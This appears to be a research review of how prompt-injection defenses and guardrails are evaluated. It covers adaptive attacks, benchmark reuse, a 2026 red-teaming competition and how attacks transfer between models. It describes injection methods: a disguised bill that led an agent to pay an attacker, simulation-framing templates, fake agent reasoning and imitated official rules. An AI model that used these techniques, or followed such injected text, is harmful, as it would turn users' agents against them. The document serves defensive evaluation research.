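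The score of an injection x is the number of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wants:

S(x) = Σ over cases c: 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case c, given x]

The cases are different user requests that lead the agent to read the same document, so a good injection must work without knowledge of the request, as it would have to on a real web page. The attacking model's only feedback is these counts. Its instructions describe the main types of defense but don't specify which one is running. This attacker is much weaker than the one in the retest of the twelve defenses, which had far more queries and better feedback.

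In the banking case, PIGuard deleted nearly all of the "important message" text and left the agent with a harmless fragment. AutoDojo's replacement looked like part of the bill, a trick criminals also use on human clerks. It listed a small verification fee, a payee's account number and a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard let all of it through, and the agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

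### Results by defense

AutoDojo tested ten defenses on five models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) under the "important message" attack (static) and under AutoDojo's own injections (adaptive), along with benign utility.

| Defense | GPT-4o-mini: static → adaptive | GPT-4o-mini: benign utility | Haiku 4.5: static → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% → 52.4% | 66.7% | 0.3% → 1.8% |
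| Reminder to ignore instructions in data | 39.3% → 40.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% → 1.0% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% → 46.8% | 59.6% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.2% → 49.4% | 63.2% | 0.0% → 1.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% → 28.0% | 43.9% | 0.0% → 0.8% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% → 15.4% | 47.4% | 2.8% → 1.3% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% → 33.4% | 64.9% | 0.0% → 1.5% |
| Progent | 8.2% → 7.7% | 63.2% | 0.0% → 0.5% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% → 6.4% | 49.1% | 0.3% → 1.5% |
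| CaMeL | 0.0% → 0.0% | 26.3% | 0.3% → 0.5% |
| ROPE | 6.4% → 4.4% | 59.6% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard scored the same as CaMeL on the static test, but their scores differed by 28 points on the adaptive test. PIGuard, Protect AI and DataFilter try to recognize malicious text, and they did much worse once the text changed. The last four defenses in the table restrict what the agent can do, and none had an adaptive ASR above 9% on any of the five models.

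CaMeL was the most consistent defense, with an ASR between 0% and 1.8% on all five models under both attacks. One model writes a program based on the user's request before seeing any outside data. A second model reads the data but can't use tools, and a set of rules checks where the details of each action came from. Rewording an injection doesn't change its origin, so it helps the attacker little.

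CaMeL reduced benign utility by 25 to 51 points, depending on the model, and on four of the five models it reduced utility more than any other defense did. A rule against acting on details from outside documents can also block legitimate tasks, such as paying a genuine bill to the account number printed on it. ROPE, which tracks the origin of sensitive details in a similar way, lowered benign utility by only seven points on GPT-4o-mini. Some of the AutoDojo researchers, including the lead author, also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

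The loss of utility is harder to justify on Haiku 4.5. DRIFT, which plans the agent's steps in advance and checks for departures from that plan, lowered benign utility from 70.2% to 45.6% while reducing the adaptive ASR from 1.8% to 1.5%, a difference of one case.

In several rows, AutoDojo did worse than the static attack it started from. Without a defense, its ASR was six points lower on GPT-4o-mini and 16 points lower on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This happened because AutoDojo has to report a newly written injection, even if one of its starting texts works better. Its subtler injections get past filters more easily but are less forceful as commands. A real attacker could use whichever text works, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide to the risk. Even that figure is a minimum, since running AutoDojo for 12 rounds instead of six raised its ASR against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%.

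The three text filters were also all weaker when users told the agent to do whatever a document says, such as everything on a to-do list. An injection in such a list can look like just another item. For these open-ended requests, AutoDojo's attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 54% with PIGuard, 54% with DataFilter and 46% with Protect AI, compared with 17%, 20% and 4% for requests that fully specified the action.

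This resembles a correlated blind spot, but shared testing is an unlikely cause. The undefended model was also much more vulnerable to open-ended requests (79% compared with 32%), which points to the kind of difficulty Eckhardt and Lee described. The evidence is thin, because the open-ended group has only 24 cases built from four user tasks. AutoDojo wrote separate injections for each filter, so the figures don't show that one text would get past all three filters.

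Defenses may also overfit to AgentDojo's user tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) offers more open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and AutoDojo ran most of the same defenses on them. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent reduced benign utility by less than four points on AgentDojo, but from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn. *AgentDyn* likewise found that defenses which kept GPT-4o useful on AgentDojo made it much less useful on the new tasks. Harder tasks could explain these drops as well as overfitting could. Either way, a deployer relying on AgentDojo would have badly underestimated the loss of utility.

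### Forty cases chosen because they were vulnerable

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports a sharper contrast between static and adaptive attacks. It tested seven existing defenses and a new method, which trains an agent to check each action against the user's request, on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign each had an ASR of at most 6% under every static attack. Under the strongest adaptive attack, a search modeled on the one in the retest of the twelve defenses, their ASRs were 50%, 30% and 25%, respectively.

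The static-attack figures come from 420 cases, but the adaptive-attack figures come from only 40 because those attacks were too resource-intensive to run on as many. The researchers chose ten cases per environment, taking only those in which at least one simple fixed attack had already beaten the undefended model. They preferred cases in which the agent also completed the user's task, so that there was task performance for the defense to preserve.

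This selection makes the adaptive figures higher than they would be across the whole benchmark. If a share v of all cases is as vulnerable as the chosen 40, and the search succeeds at rate a in those and at rate r in the rest, the overall ASR is

v × a + (1 − v) × r

The study did not measure r. If a fifth of all cases were this vulnerable, PIGuard's 50% would fall to 10% across all cases if the search never succeeded on the rest, and to 18% if it succeeded on a tenth of them. Both figures are far below 50% but still higher than PIGuard's static scores.

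Comparisons within the 40 cases are more reliable because every defense faced the same selection. The strongest search succeeded in 23 cases with no defense and in 20 with PIGuard, a difference that could be chance. Averaged over all six adaptive attacks, the ASR was 32.1% with no defense and 33.8% with PIGuard, so PIGuard gave no measurable protection where the model was most vulnerable. MetaSecAlign reduced the average to 12.5%, and the study's own method reduced it to 2.9%. The study did not test CaMeL.

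The strongest adaptive attack succeeded in only 23 of the 40 cases (57.5%), even though simple fixed attacks had already beaten the undefended model in all 40, so the results also show a limit of the search. As with AutoDojo, an adaptive ASR depends partly on the attacker's skill, so a low ASR is weaker evidence of safety than a high ASR is of danger.

### Safer systems or an uninformative test

A near-zero score can mean that systems have become safer against the attacks in the test, that those attacks no longer provide information about anything else, or both. The static score can't distinguish these cases, because it would fall in the same way whether a developer had fixed the underlying weakness or had merely trained the model to recognize "important message".

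New attacks can show whether a low score reflects real progress, provided that the same attacks work on other systems. In 2025, new attacks raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack success rate from 11% to 81%. AutoDojo's injections succeeded against Haiku 4.5 in only 1.8% of cases with no added defense, while the same method reached 52.4% on GPT-4o-mini. Haiku 4.5 also completed 64% of user tasks during these attacks, so it did not resist them merely by doing nothing. Its low score therefore reflects real progress, at least against an attacker with six rounds and little feedback.

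Results from outside AgentDojo are similar. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed. The agent had explicit rules against revealing secrets, and the skill of the participants is unknown. Stronger attackers still succeed. Kurakin and colleagues' teams of AI attackers did, and people successfully attacked all 13 models in a later competition run by the security company Gray Swan.

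Haiku 4.5 is a safer model, but the built-in attacks don't help compare defenses on it. AutoDojo's injections are only slightly more useful, since each of the ten defenses lets through between one and seven of 389 attacks. To rank defenses, researchers need either a stronger attacker or a more vulnerable model, which may not be the one a company uses.

Once a shared test is saturated, it also has less effect on defenses. In Popov and Littlewood's model, tests change programs only by exposing failures that developers repair. A test that every candidate passes prompts no repairs and gives a deployer no reason to choose one product over another. If AgentDojo's fixed attacks have given defenses common weaknesses, they probably did so while the attacks still worked, when developers were training against them and choosing the designs that scored best.

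## Image recognition: a decade of test-set reuse with little overfitting

Image recognition researchers were reusing the same tests long before AdvBench appeared in 2023, and their experience is the best evidence against assuming that reuse causes overfitting. For about ten years they compared models on two public collections of labeled pictures, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet (a thousand). They often tuned their models on the same images used to test them, which in theory should eventually have inflated their scores.

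### Two rebuilt test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for overfitting by making new test sets the same way as the old ones. They took unused images from the same sources and had people label them under the original instructions. This gave them 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, none of which had influenced any existing model.

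Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the drop equaled about five years of progress.

But the pattern was not what overfitting would produce. Newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test, so they should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10 they lost the least: the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either test. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to each set of results, with accuracy in percent:

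CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old ImageNet test came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, each of those points would have come with a gain of less than one point on the new test.

### The dispute over the drop

The drop in accuracy has three possible parts:

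A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

Here A is a model's accuracy, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of images they represent. The first bracket is overfitting from test-set reuse, the second is the effect of the new images being harder, and the third is chance, at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images.

Recht and colleagues thought the new images were harder. An image's selection frequency is the share of online workers who said it showed the object in its label. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old score when the new images matched the selection frequencies of the old ImageNet test, but 2.1 points above it when the researchers took the images with the highest frequencies. Small decisions about which correctly labeled images to keep could therefore move accuracy by about 14 points.

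Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per picture, some confusing pictures had high selection frequencies by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times and keeping those that always land heads, which look two-headed but are still fair. When 40 workers judged each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

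The correction reduces the drop that overfitting could explain, but it also weakens the argument from the slope, which fell to 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope of 1 still means that newer models kept their whole lead over older ones. Neither study rules out that reuse inflated every model's score equally, though the corrected figure suggests any such effect is only a few points.

### A hundred and twenty competitions

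Competitions on the website Kaggle avoid the problem of harder images by randomly splitting each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants aren't told which items are in which part. They see their public score after each submission and can keep adjusting their models to raise it, but they learn their private score, which decides the winner, only at the end. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of overfitting.

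Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was within two points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. Five had larger gaps, but one of those had an improper split, one had data from only seven people, and the other three had very small test sets.

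Overfitting was slightly more visible among the best submissions. In the four largest accuracy competitions, Roelofs and colleagues found gaps that were often too large to be due to chance, especially in the top tenth of submissions, but were only about a percentage point. One competition had more than 35,000 submissions and still showed little sign of overfitting. Based on these results, the researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test items.

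People can overfit a leaderboard if they try. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson detection contest in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, uses private scores because its developers also found some overfitting to public ones.

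Later work mostly agrees that the effect is usually small. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a large reanalysis of model tuning in which overfitting was common and usually mild, but occasionally severe. However, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every competing model on the test set.

### Similar models protect the test but fail together

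Reusing the test set may have caused little overfitting partly because the models tended to get the same images right and wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models had had the same accuracies but made errors independently, the average would have been 62%.

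Every test score depends partly on luck, and the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. But if two models succeed and fail on nearly the same images, an unusually easy test set raises both scores by about the same amount, so luck has less influence on which model scores higher.

Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 75%, and someone picks the one with the highest score on n test images. If any two models agree on a share a of images, the winner's score will be too high by about

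2.5 × √((1 − a) / 2n)

The 2.5 is how far the best of 100 random draws typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. With 1,000 images, this gives:

| Share of images on which two models agree | Winner's score too high by | Images that both models get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (independent errors) | 3.4 points | 6.3% |
| 85% | 2.2 points | 17.5% |
| 98% | 0.8 points | 24% |

This illustration is simplified, and Mania and colleagues prove a more general bound. They calculate that, even without accounting for similarity between models, researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and have a 95% chance that every score would be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number. These guarantees assume that nobody uses earlier scores to design later models. If people do, the worst-case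 error from testing k models on n images grows like √(k/n) instead of √((ln k)/n). For 100 models and 10,000 images, that is about 10 percentage points instead of 2.

As the models become more alike, the winner's score becomes more reliable, but two models also fail together more often, as the last column of the table shows. In the real data, all 66 models got the same 4.7% of the images wrong. If their errors were independent, this would practically never happen, since the average model is right about three-quarters of the time. A shared attack corpus could therefore rank defenses correctly even if they have serious correlated blind spots.

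The ImageNet models shared a test set, but they also learned from the same training images, often by similar methods, and some of the images counted as errors for every model may be mislabeled. Mania and colleagues leave open why the models are so similar, so their data can't show that the shared test set contributed to the similarity.

### A shared test that attacks each defense afresh

Researchers can share a test without reusing the same inputs. After many defenses against adversarial examples had been broken, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard program that searches for new image alterations against each defense.

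AutoAttack combines four searches. Two follow the gradient and adjust their step size automatically, but use different measures of the classifier's error. Another looks for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it works without a gradient. A defense fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. The variety helps because a defense can stop one search and not another. One model still classified 89% of images correctly under one of the gradient searches and none under the other.

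Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involve no randomness and measured robust accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under attack. For 48 of the 49, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The one exception differed by 0.03 points. A well-known model that used adversarial training lost only three points, from 47% to 44%. AutoAttack also lowered robust accuracy for all nine randomized models tested, seven of them by more than 10 points. In this case, a shared test exposed weaknesses that developers had missed when they tested their own defenses.

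In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard. They excluded models that have no usable gradient, behave randomly or run an optimization for each image, because these features often hide weaknesses without fixing them. They also invited adaptive attacks from outsiders, to keep developers from fitting their defenses to AutoAttack.

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of one model that met these rules. The model's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.4%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient searches, although it uses less information, which suggested that the model's gradient was masked. AutoAttack now displays a warning when this happens.

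RobustBench is still the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), and its leaderboard offers some evidence of how much AutoAttack now overstates defenses' robustness. In April 2026, RobustBench listed MeanSparse, a component that developers can add to a finished model. It appeared to raise the leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, accuracy was 73.10%, slightly worse than without it. The same thing happened on RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 categories, where robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. These gaps are small compared with those of 2020.

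Defenses that break the leaderboard's rules can still be badly overrated. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a partly random defense that had withstood several leading attacks. Adaptive attacks reduced its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Robustness under AutoAttack seems to carry over to new images. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on variants of that dataset. But the leading models all used versions of adversarial training, and altered images that fooled one robust model often fooled others. As with ordinary images, the shared test was useful even though the models had weaknesses in common, and their similar designs alone may explain those weaknesses.

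### Which conditions hold for attack corpora

Reusing a test is fairly safe if its items come from the same source as future inputs, nobody chooses those inputs to cause failures, and developers keep the test items out of training. It also helps if the test is large and each submission reveals little about it.

Kaggle's random split ensures that the public and private items come from the same source, and the rebuilt ImageNet test closely matched the original. New attacks, by contrast, may use formats, languages and pretexts that are missing from an older corpus. ImageNet models scored more than 11 points lower after even a slight change in the choice of pictures, and some guardrail classifiers dropped far more on unfamiliar prompts. The ImageNet models kept their ranking, whereas the best guardrail on Young's public prompts came fifth on the new ones.

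An attacker makes a bigger difference. If a classifier gets 5% of ordinary photographs wrong, its users will see mistakes about 5% of the time, but an attacker who finds out which inputs it gets wrong can send only those. The well-known adversarially trained model in Croce and Hein's test correctly classified about 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but only 44% of the same images under attack. The first figure could remain accurate after years of test-set reuse and still not predict the second. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) accordingly calls defending against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

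Image researchers used test scores to tune their models but generally did not train on the test images. A developer learns only a little about the test from a score, whereas a model trained on the test items can memorize the answers. Some developers of language models, such as K2's team, train on public test sets.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench also have far fewer than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. In the example with 100 models that agree on 85% of items, a 100-item test would overstate the winner's score by about 6.9 points instead of 2.2.

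Detailed scores can make reuse riskier. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt argued that a leaderboard can stay reliable after many submissions if people respond only to clear improvements on the previous best score. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that this protection can weaken when a benchmark scores several criteria and people can weight them as they like. In some cases, the harm from reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Attack tests often give separate scores for different kinds of attack, so a developer may learn more from these scores than from a single accuracy figure.

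A deployer who uses a large corpus only to pick the best of a few finished guardrails is therefore unlikely to cause much overfitting. Training on the corpus or patching its particular prompts is riskier, and even careful reuse won't reveal attacks that the corpus leaves out. A shared search procedure like AutoAttack can find some of those attacks, but it relies on a fixed limit on how much an input can be altered, which text lacks.

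## A 2026 red-teaming competition: attacks that work on many models

Testers of language models still rely partly on people to invent attacks. Gray Swan held a three-week public competition to collect such attacks, working with CAISI, several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The organizers then replayed successful attack texts on all the models in the competition. Nasr and colleagues had not done this with their twelve defenses, and Jain and colleagues had done it with only 62 attacks.

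### What counted as a successful attack

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools such as email, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. In each one, the agent has an ordinary task and the attacker controls one piece of the data it reads. For example, a user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker writes a marketing email to try to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

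The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model graded the agent's final reply on up to three criteria, such as showing no sign of the injection. The reply needed at least 7 out of 10 on each criterion. Nine scenarios used only one of the two checks.

Participants had an easier job than real attackers in most respects. They could read the conversation up to the injection, they knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organizers had asked developers to switch off any extra filters. But each attack had only one turn to work. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. This is reassuring because Anthropic had proposed the competition and its models did best.

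The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 leading models of the time, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The attack success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including rough first drafts, so they look low next to the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Excluding four pilot scenarios, that share was 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

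More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and scores on a test of advanced science questions was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

### Replaying 2,679 attacks on every model

For the transfer test, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each of these 2,679 attacks once on every competing model that could handle the scenario, and on two models that had not competed.

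| Model the attacks had already beaten | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks transferred well from robust models to vulnerable ones but poorly in the other direction. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou had earlier put the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15% to 50%, based on results from Gray Swan's platform. Such an average is hard to interpret because the transfer rate depends on the direction.

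If attacks differed only in strength and models only in resistance, any attack that beat Opus 4.5 would also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, while an attack that beat Gemini would beat Opus only about 6% of the time (0.5/8.5). If the two models' failures were unrelated, the figures would be 8.5% and 0.5%. In the replay, attacks that had beaten Opus worked at least 44% of the time on every other model, while attacks that had beaten any given model outside the Claude family worked at most 10% of the time on Opus. These results are much closer to the first pattern than to independence, especially since attacks often failed even when retried on the same model.

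The comparison is rough. The 44 attacks come from the minority of scenarios in which anyone beat Opus, and those scenarios are presumably the easiest. Participants could also adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another, which makes attacks seem to transfer on their own more than they do. The effective pool of attackers was also small, since 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity.

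Gray Swan published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, but none of the closed models. It withheld most of the other attacks from the public. The 95 are about a third of the Qwen attacks in the replay. Each attack was tried only once on each model, so a few of the 95 might succeed on a closed model if repeated. Still, a tester who practiced only on Qwen would have collected many attacks that are little use for judging Claude or GPT-5.

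Newer versions of a model can also be less vulnerable to old attacks. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed against 16% of the texts, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the difference arises because 344 of the texts had already worked on the older model.

### How universal the "universal" attacks were

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that needed only small changes to work elsewhere. They converted each successful text into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then linked texts whose lists were very similar. Five of the resulting groups spanned at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 texts that present the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls. Between them, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several developers. Texts in another group, which imitate official rules, worked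 in eight scenarios and on five models.

"Universal" overstates this result. Twenty-one scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, so the 63 texts can account for at most a third of them, although the sampling may have left out others. One participant wrote all 63, and three other individuals wrote all the texts in three of the remaining groups. This shows that a skilled person can make one template work in many combinations, which is a weaker finding than a single text working in all of them.

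An attack's broad strategy only weakly predicted whether it would succeed. The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, whose success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%, compared with 3.2% overall. Inserting fake reasoning for the agent to continue was among the best strategies against GPT, Claude and the open models. The other effective strategies varied by model family. Fake formatting worked relatively well on GPT and Claude, while the open models were more vulnerable to other tricks.

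CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that the universal attacks may exploit weaknesses in how models follow instructions. This is plausible because each of these agents receives its user's instructions and the attacker's text in the same stream of words. If that is the cause, the attacks would transfer even between models whose developers had never used the same test.

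### Making two models more alike

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, show experimentally that a weakness can spread without a shared attack test. They first tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also measured how similarly any two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 prompts that a model represents most similarly, and drew a link to each. The similarity of two models is the share of links they have in common:

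similarity = (links found in both models) / (links found in either model)

No pair of highly similar models had poor transfer between them, though some dissimilar pairs had good transfer.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. They trained a "student" model to imitate the responses of a "teacher" from another family to 52,000 harmless requests, and also trained the student on its own earlier refusals so that it would keep refusing. Training a Qwen model to imitate a larger Gemma model raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that worked strongly on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

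The teacher model stayed the same, and the student's training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. Models that companies train on one another's output could therefore acquire the same weaknesses, even if each company tested its model on a private set of attacks.

### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

Language models also make similar mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time when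 both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice.

The researchers then estimated how much different factors raised this agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. So as models improve, their remaining mistakes may become more alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

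A leaderboard with a faulty answer key would produce some of this effect, because two accurate models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, for both people and models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether one can predict shared mistakes from the way models write. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the replies compress together:

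distance(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C is the size of a text after compression, and xy is the two texts joined. If x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and the two together to 700, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. Two replies built in the same way share patterns, so they compress well together and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou subtracted the distance expected from shuffled versions of the same replies, which removes the effects of length and character frequency.

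Models whose writing differed more gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning. It accounted for roughly 5% of the remaining variation and was clear on only four of the individual benchmarks. Even so, panels of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally able panels.

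Both studies concern exam-style questions, and two models that give the same wrong answers about chemistry aren't necessarily vulnerable to the same injection. Neither study tracked which tests the developers had used.

### How much agreement should one expect?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that "too much agreement" has no meaning until someone decides how much agreement to expect. Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues, whose data it reanalyzes. A common baseline uses only the two models' accuracies, p₁ and p₂:

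expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This treats every question as equally hard. When Jo and colleagues let difficulty vary between questions, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

But in practice, analysts estimate difficulty from the results of the models themselves. An invented example shows how much this matters. Two guardrails each stop 80 of 100 attacks. Both stop the 60 easy ones, and each stops 20 of the 40 hard ones. Among the hard attacks, both stop 13, both miss 13, and they disagree on 14, so they agree on 86 of the 100 attacks.

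| How the analyst sets the baseline | Expected agreement | Actual agreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate of 80% | 68 | 86 | +18 |
| Easy and hard attacks, identified by testing many other guardrails | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| Difficulty of each attack, judged from these two guardrails alone | 93 | 86 | −7 |

The last row is wrong because the analyst assumes the 13 attacks that beat both guardrails are unstoppable. Joint failure then looks inevitable, so the statistics no longer show the shared weakness. The excess in the second row also depends on which attacks are included. If the analyst drops the 60 easy ones, the guardrails agree on 65% of the rest, compared with an expected 50%, so the excess grows from 6 percentage points to 15.

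Jo and colleagues found the same thing in real data. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, they saw hardly any correlation, but it emerged as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They still accept some evidence of monoculture in the more varied Hugging Face data, where models fell into two clusters that matched their origins better than their abilities.

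A deployer deciding whether to buy a second guardrail can ignore much of this dispute. In the example, 13 attacks get past both guardrails, whatever the reason, compared with the four expected if the guardrails failed independently. The baseline matters for explaining why so many attacks get past both.

### Attributing the transfer to shared tests

The competition data can't establish that cause. The 13 models differ in developer, training text, size and safety training all at once, and the replay doesn't show which attack corpora each developer used. The transfer that Dziemian and colleagues found could come from a gap common to every test set, but it could also come from differences in attack strength, similar training text, or the basic difficulty of telling instructions from data.

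Shared tests may not be the main cause. Every developer could download the same public tests, yet success rates differed by a factor of 17. The attack that transferred most widely relies on pretending that a situation isn't real, one of the oldest tricks in public jailbreak collections. A developer might still have missed it in prompt injections, since AgentDojo's standard attack uses a different approach. Angell and colleagues also increased transfer without giving the two models any attack test in common.

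Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain when shared data should matter. They consider several models trained on one dataset and ask how often all of them fail on the same case. If the dataset contains what a model needs to get the case right, retraining with fresh randomness can produce models that fail on different cases. If a rare kind of case is missing altogether, all the models may fail on it, however many there are. The chance that n random examples miss a kind of case with frequency p is

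(1 − p)ⁿ

If a kind of attack makes up one in 1,000 examples, the chance that a randomly drawn training set contains none of it is 37% with 1,000 examples and 0.7% with 5,000. This is the training-data counterpart of Popov and Littlewood's result about shared test suites.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could isolate the effect of a shared corpus by using four base models from separate training runs and four attack corpora of equal size, each covering different families of attack. Researchers would harden a separate copy of each base model against each corpus, which would give 16 defended models. They would then attack all 16 with the same texts, using methods that appear in none of the corpora, and repeat each text several times because a model's response to the same text can vary.

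The 16 models form 120 pairs. In 24 of these, the models share a corpus but not a base model, in another 24 they share a base model but not a corpus, and in 72 they share neither. The effect of sharing a corpus is

Δ = P(both fail | same corpus, different base models) − P(both fail | different corpora, different base models)

Every model appears equally often in both kinds of pair and faces the same attacks, so an attack that is hard for every model to resist raises both terms equally. The comparison doesn't require choosing a baseline for independence, which answers most of Jo and colleagues' objection. Repeating the calculation for pairs that share only a base model would show whether the corpus or the base model matters more.

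Four corpora may be too few, since a chance gap in one could dominate the result. Adding corpora and families of attack would help more than adding prompts. Researchers would also want to compare the effects of training on a corpus with those of milder uses, such as picking the best of several finished models.

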